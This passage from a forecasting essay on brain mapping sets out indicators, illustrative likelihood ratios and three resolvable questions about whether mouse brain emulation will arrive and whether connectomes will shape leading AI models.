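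A blind test would avoid much of this argument. Researchers could train each animal to fear one of four sounds, map its brain and give the map to a second team that doesn't know the sound. The second team would have a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the sound for one animal and a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it for five in a row.

Cost is an obstacle even to mapping small animals' brains. Schons expects further fly connectomes to cost a few hundred thousand dollars each once software does the proofreading, so the prize would not pay for even one of the five brains.

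Success would be strong evidence for emulation, since it would show that maps preserve something an individual has learned. It would matter less for AI, because developers would want the brain's learning rule rather than one stored memory.

### The indicators

The last column of the table gives an illustrative likelihood ratio for meeting each threshold within five years. The emulation ratios apply to the claim that a convincing mouse emulation will exist by 2045. The AI ratios again apply to the claim that a connectome will make an important difference to a leading model within ten years, except in the scaling row, where the claim is that a lasting stall has begun.

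| Indicator | Current value | Source | Threshold | Forecast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading cost per mouse neuron | About $1,000 | Schons | $10, including imaging | Emulation dates (2) |
| Share of a brain's neurons recorded at once | Zebrafish 80%, worm 50%, mouse 1% | Zanichelli and colleagues | Over 90% in any animal, fast enough to see single spikes | Emulation dates (1.5) |
| Accuracy on unseen perturbations | Fly: 84% of yes-or-no predictions outside the large screen. Worm: the wiring model fails to predict response strength | Shiu and colleagues; Randi and colleagues | A model explains over half the variation in response strength when researchers stimulate new neurons | Emulation dates (4) |
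| Wiring and activity from the same animal | One whole zebrafish brain, still unfinished | Janelia | Five finished whole brains | Emulation dates (2) |
| ZAPBench error | 0.0176 one step ahead, without wiring | Bicker | Real wiring cuts the error by 5% against tuned rewired controls | Emulation dates (2); neither if the error falls without wiring |
| Learning that matches the animal over days | None | Zanichelli and colleagues | A model predicts what individual animals learn and forget over three days | Emulation dates (10), AI dates (3) |
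| Memory decoded from a preserved brain | None | Carboncopies Foundation | Success in a blind test | Emulation dates (3) |
| Advantage over rewired controls at growing scale | 14 points on a simple language task, at one network size | Cho and colleagues | The lead holds when each network has its own tuning and training computation grows 100-fold | AI dates (5) |
| Hiring or spending by AI laboratories | Google has a long-standing connectomics team | Januszewski and Jain | A team that trains leading models hires people to search connectomes for methods | AI dates (1.5) |
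| Signs that scaling has stalled | No lasting stall | AI developers' published results | Two years in which ten times more computing power brings no clear gain | AI dates, later (6) |
| "Uploaded animal" videos | Several in 2026 | Gizmodo | None | Neither (1.1) |

Other forecasters will choose different ratios, but the order of the ratios matters more than their exact values. Simply multiplying the emulation rows together would count some evidence twice, because progress on one indicator can make progress on another less surprising. Cheaper proofreading, for example, would lead to more paired datasets.

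### Reading the less obvious rows

Falling costs are the classic leading indicator, but forecasters should count finished maps, not software announcements. Janelia expects the zebrafish map to take about 35 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 hours a year, that is

35 × 2,000 ÷ 140,000 = 0.5 hours per neuron

which is about the same as for the recent fly maps, despite the better software. The $10 threshold comes from Schons, who calculates that a mouse connectome would then cost about $1 billion.

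Learning has the highest ratio in the table for emulation because it requires nearly everything else to work. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long they can learn, from seconds to years. Current fly models learn to avoid a smell in a few simulated training sessions, using rules the modellers wrote. To match an animal's learning over days, a model would need the real rules for how synapses change, and AI developers might be able to use those rules too.

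Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study, led from Columbia University, of a hindbrain circuit in the elephantnose fish that learns to predict what the fish will sense. The researchers combined the circuit's connectome with other data to build what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. Forecasters interested in AI should probably watch studies like this more closely than the next whole-brain map. But this study has not yet led to a better training method for AI, so on its own it should get a ratio not much above 1.

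Results from comparisons with rewired controls depend on what the researchers measure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) found that in a model of a fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the size of the overall response, while the exact wiring affects where signals go. An AI developer can copy the number and strength of connections without a connectome, so only an advantage that depends on the exact wiring should move a forecast.

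New measurements of the fly will seldom overturn these comparisons. Liu paired claims about wiring with unmeasured quantities and found only two pairs, out of 52, in which measuring the quantity could reverse the verdict. Both involved the same quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to one subtype.

A bigger connectomics budget at Google would be weak evidence that brain mapping will improve AI, even though AI companies know things that outsiders don't. Google has worked with Janelia to map the fly brain for a decade, and the help has mostly gone from AI to brain mapping. It would be stronger evidence if the people who train leading models began hiring connectomics researchers to improve those models. New companies are a weaker sign still. Carboncopies Foundation mentions Memazing, a venture by the connectomics researcher Sebastian Seung that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun publicly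 supports, but investors back many ideas that fail.

The row on scaling could move the forecast for brain-derived AI more than most of the others, even though it doesn't concern brains. The earlier estimate that brain-derived AI has about a 4 per cent chance of arriving first assumed a 15 per cent chance of a lasting stall. If two flat years are 60 per cent likely when a lasting stall has begun and 10 per cent likely otherwise (a ratio of 6), seeing them would raise the chance of a lasting stall to 51 per cent and the chance that brain-derived AI arrives first to 13 per cent.

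### Three forecasting questions

**1. Will a fish's own wiring improve predictions of its brain activity by 31 December 2028?**

This resolves Yes if a paper or preprint posted by that date reports ZAPBench results that meet all of these conditions:

- The model uses the connectome of the ZAPBench fish.
- On the held-out condition, with 4 readings of context, its mean absolute error over all 32 steps is at least 5 per cent below the average of ten or more rewired controls.
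- Each control keeps every neuron's number of connections and receives as much tuning as the real wiring.
- The error is also lower than that of the best earlier published model without wiring, scored on the same neurons.

Otherwise the question resolves No. Outside teams have 13 months between the date they may first submit papers and the deadline. The results page of Google Research's *ZAPBench* shows only the initial models, so published papers should settle the question.

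**2. Will anyone decode a memory from a preserved brain in a blind test by 31 December 2031?**

This resolves Yes if a peer-reviewed paper published by that date reports a test that meets all of these conditions:

- Each of at least five animals learned one of at least four possible associations, assigned at random.
- The decoding team worked only from images of the preserved tissue, while someone outside the team held the training records.
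- The team's score had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by guesswork. With four options, five right out of five is enough, and so is eight out of ten.

The team may study other animals beforehand, and the images may include molecular labels. Labels that mark which cells were active during training don't count, because they record activity. Winning the Aspirational Neuroscience grand prize would not be enough by itself, since its organisers might settle on a different definition.

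**3. Will a leading AI model use a method derived from a connectome by 31 December 2029?**

This resolves Yes if Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI states in a public document by that date that a general-purpose model it has released uses such a method. The document, or a paper it cites, must also meet both of these conditions:

- It traces the method to a specific pattern of connections that researchers found in a named connectome. General inspiration from the brain doesn't count.
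- It compares models with and without the method, giving both the same computing power and tuning, at three or more sizes that span a 100-fold range of training computation. At the largest size, the method must save at least 10 per cent of the computation needed to reach the same performance.

AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so the question could resolve No even if the true answer is yes. If a company would publish the details only half the time, the chances of a Yes fall from 30 and 1 per cent to 15 and 0.5 per cent. Their ratio is still 30, so a Yes is as informative as before, but a No lowers a 5 per cent forecast only to 4.3 per cent instead of 3.6.
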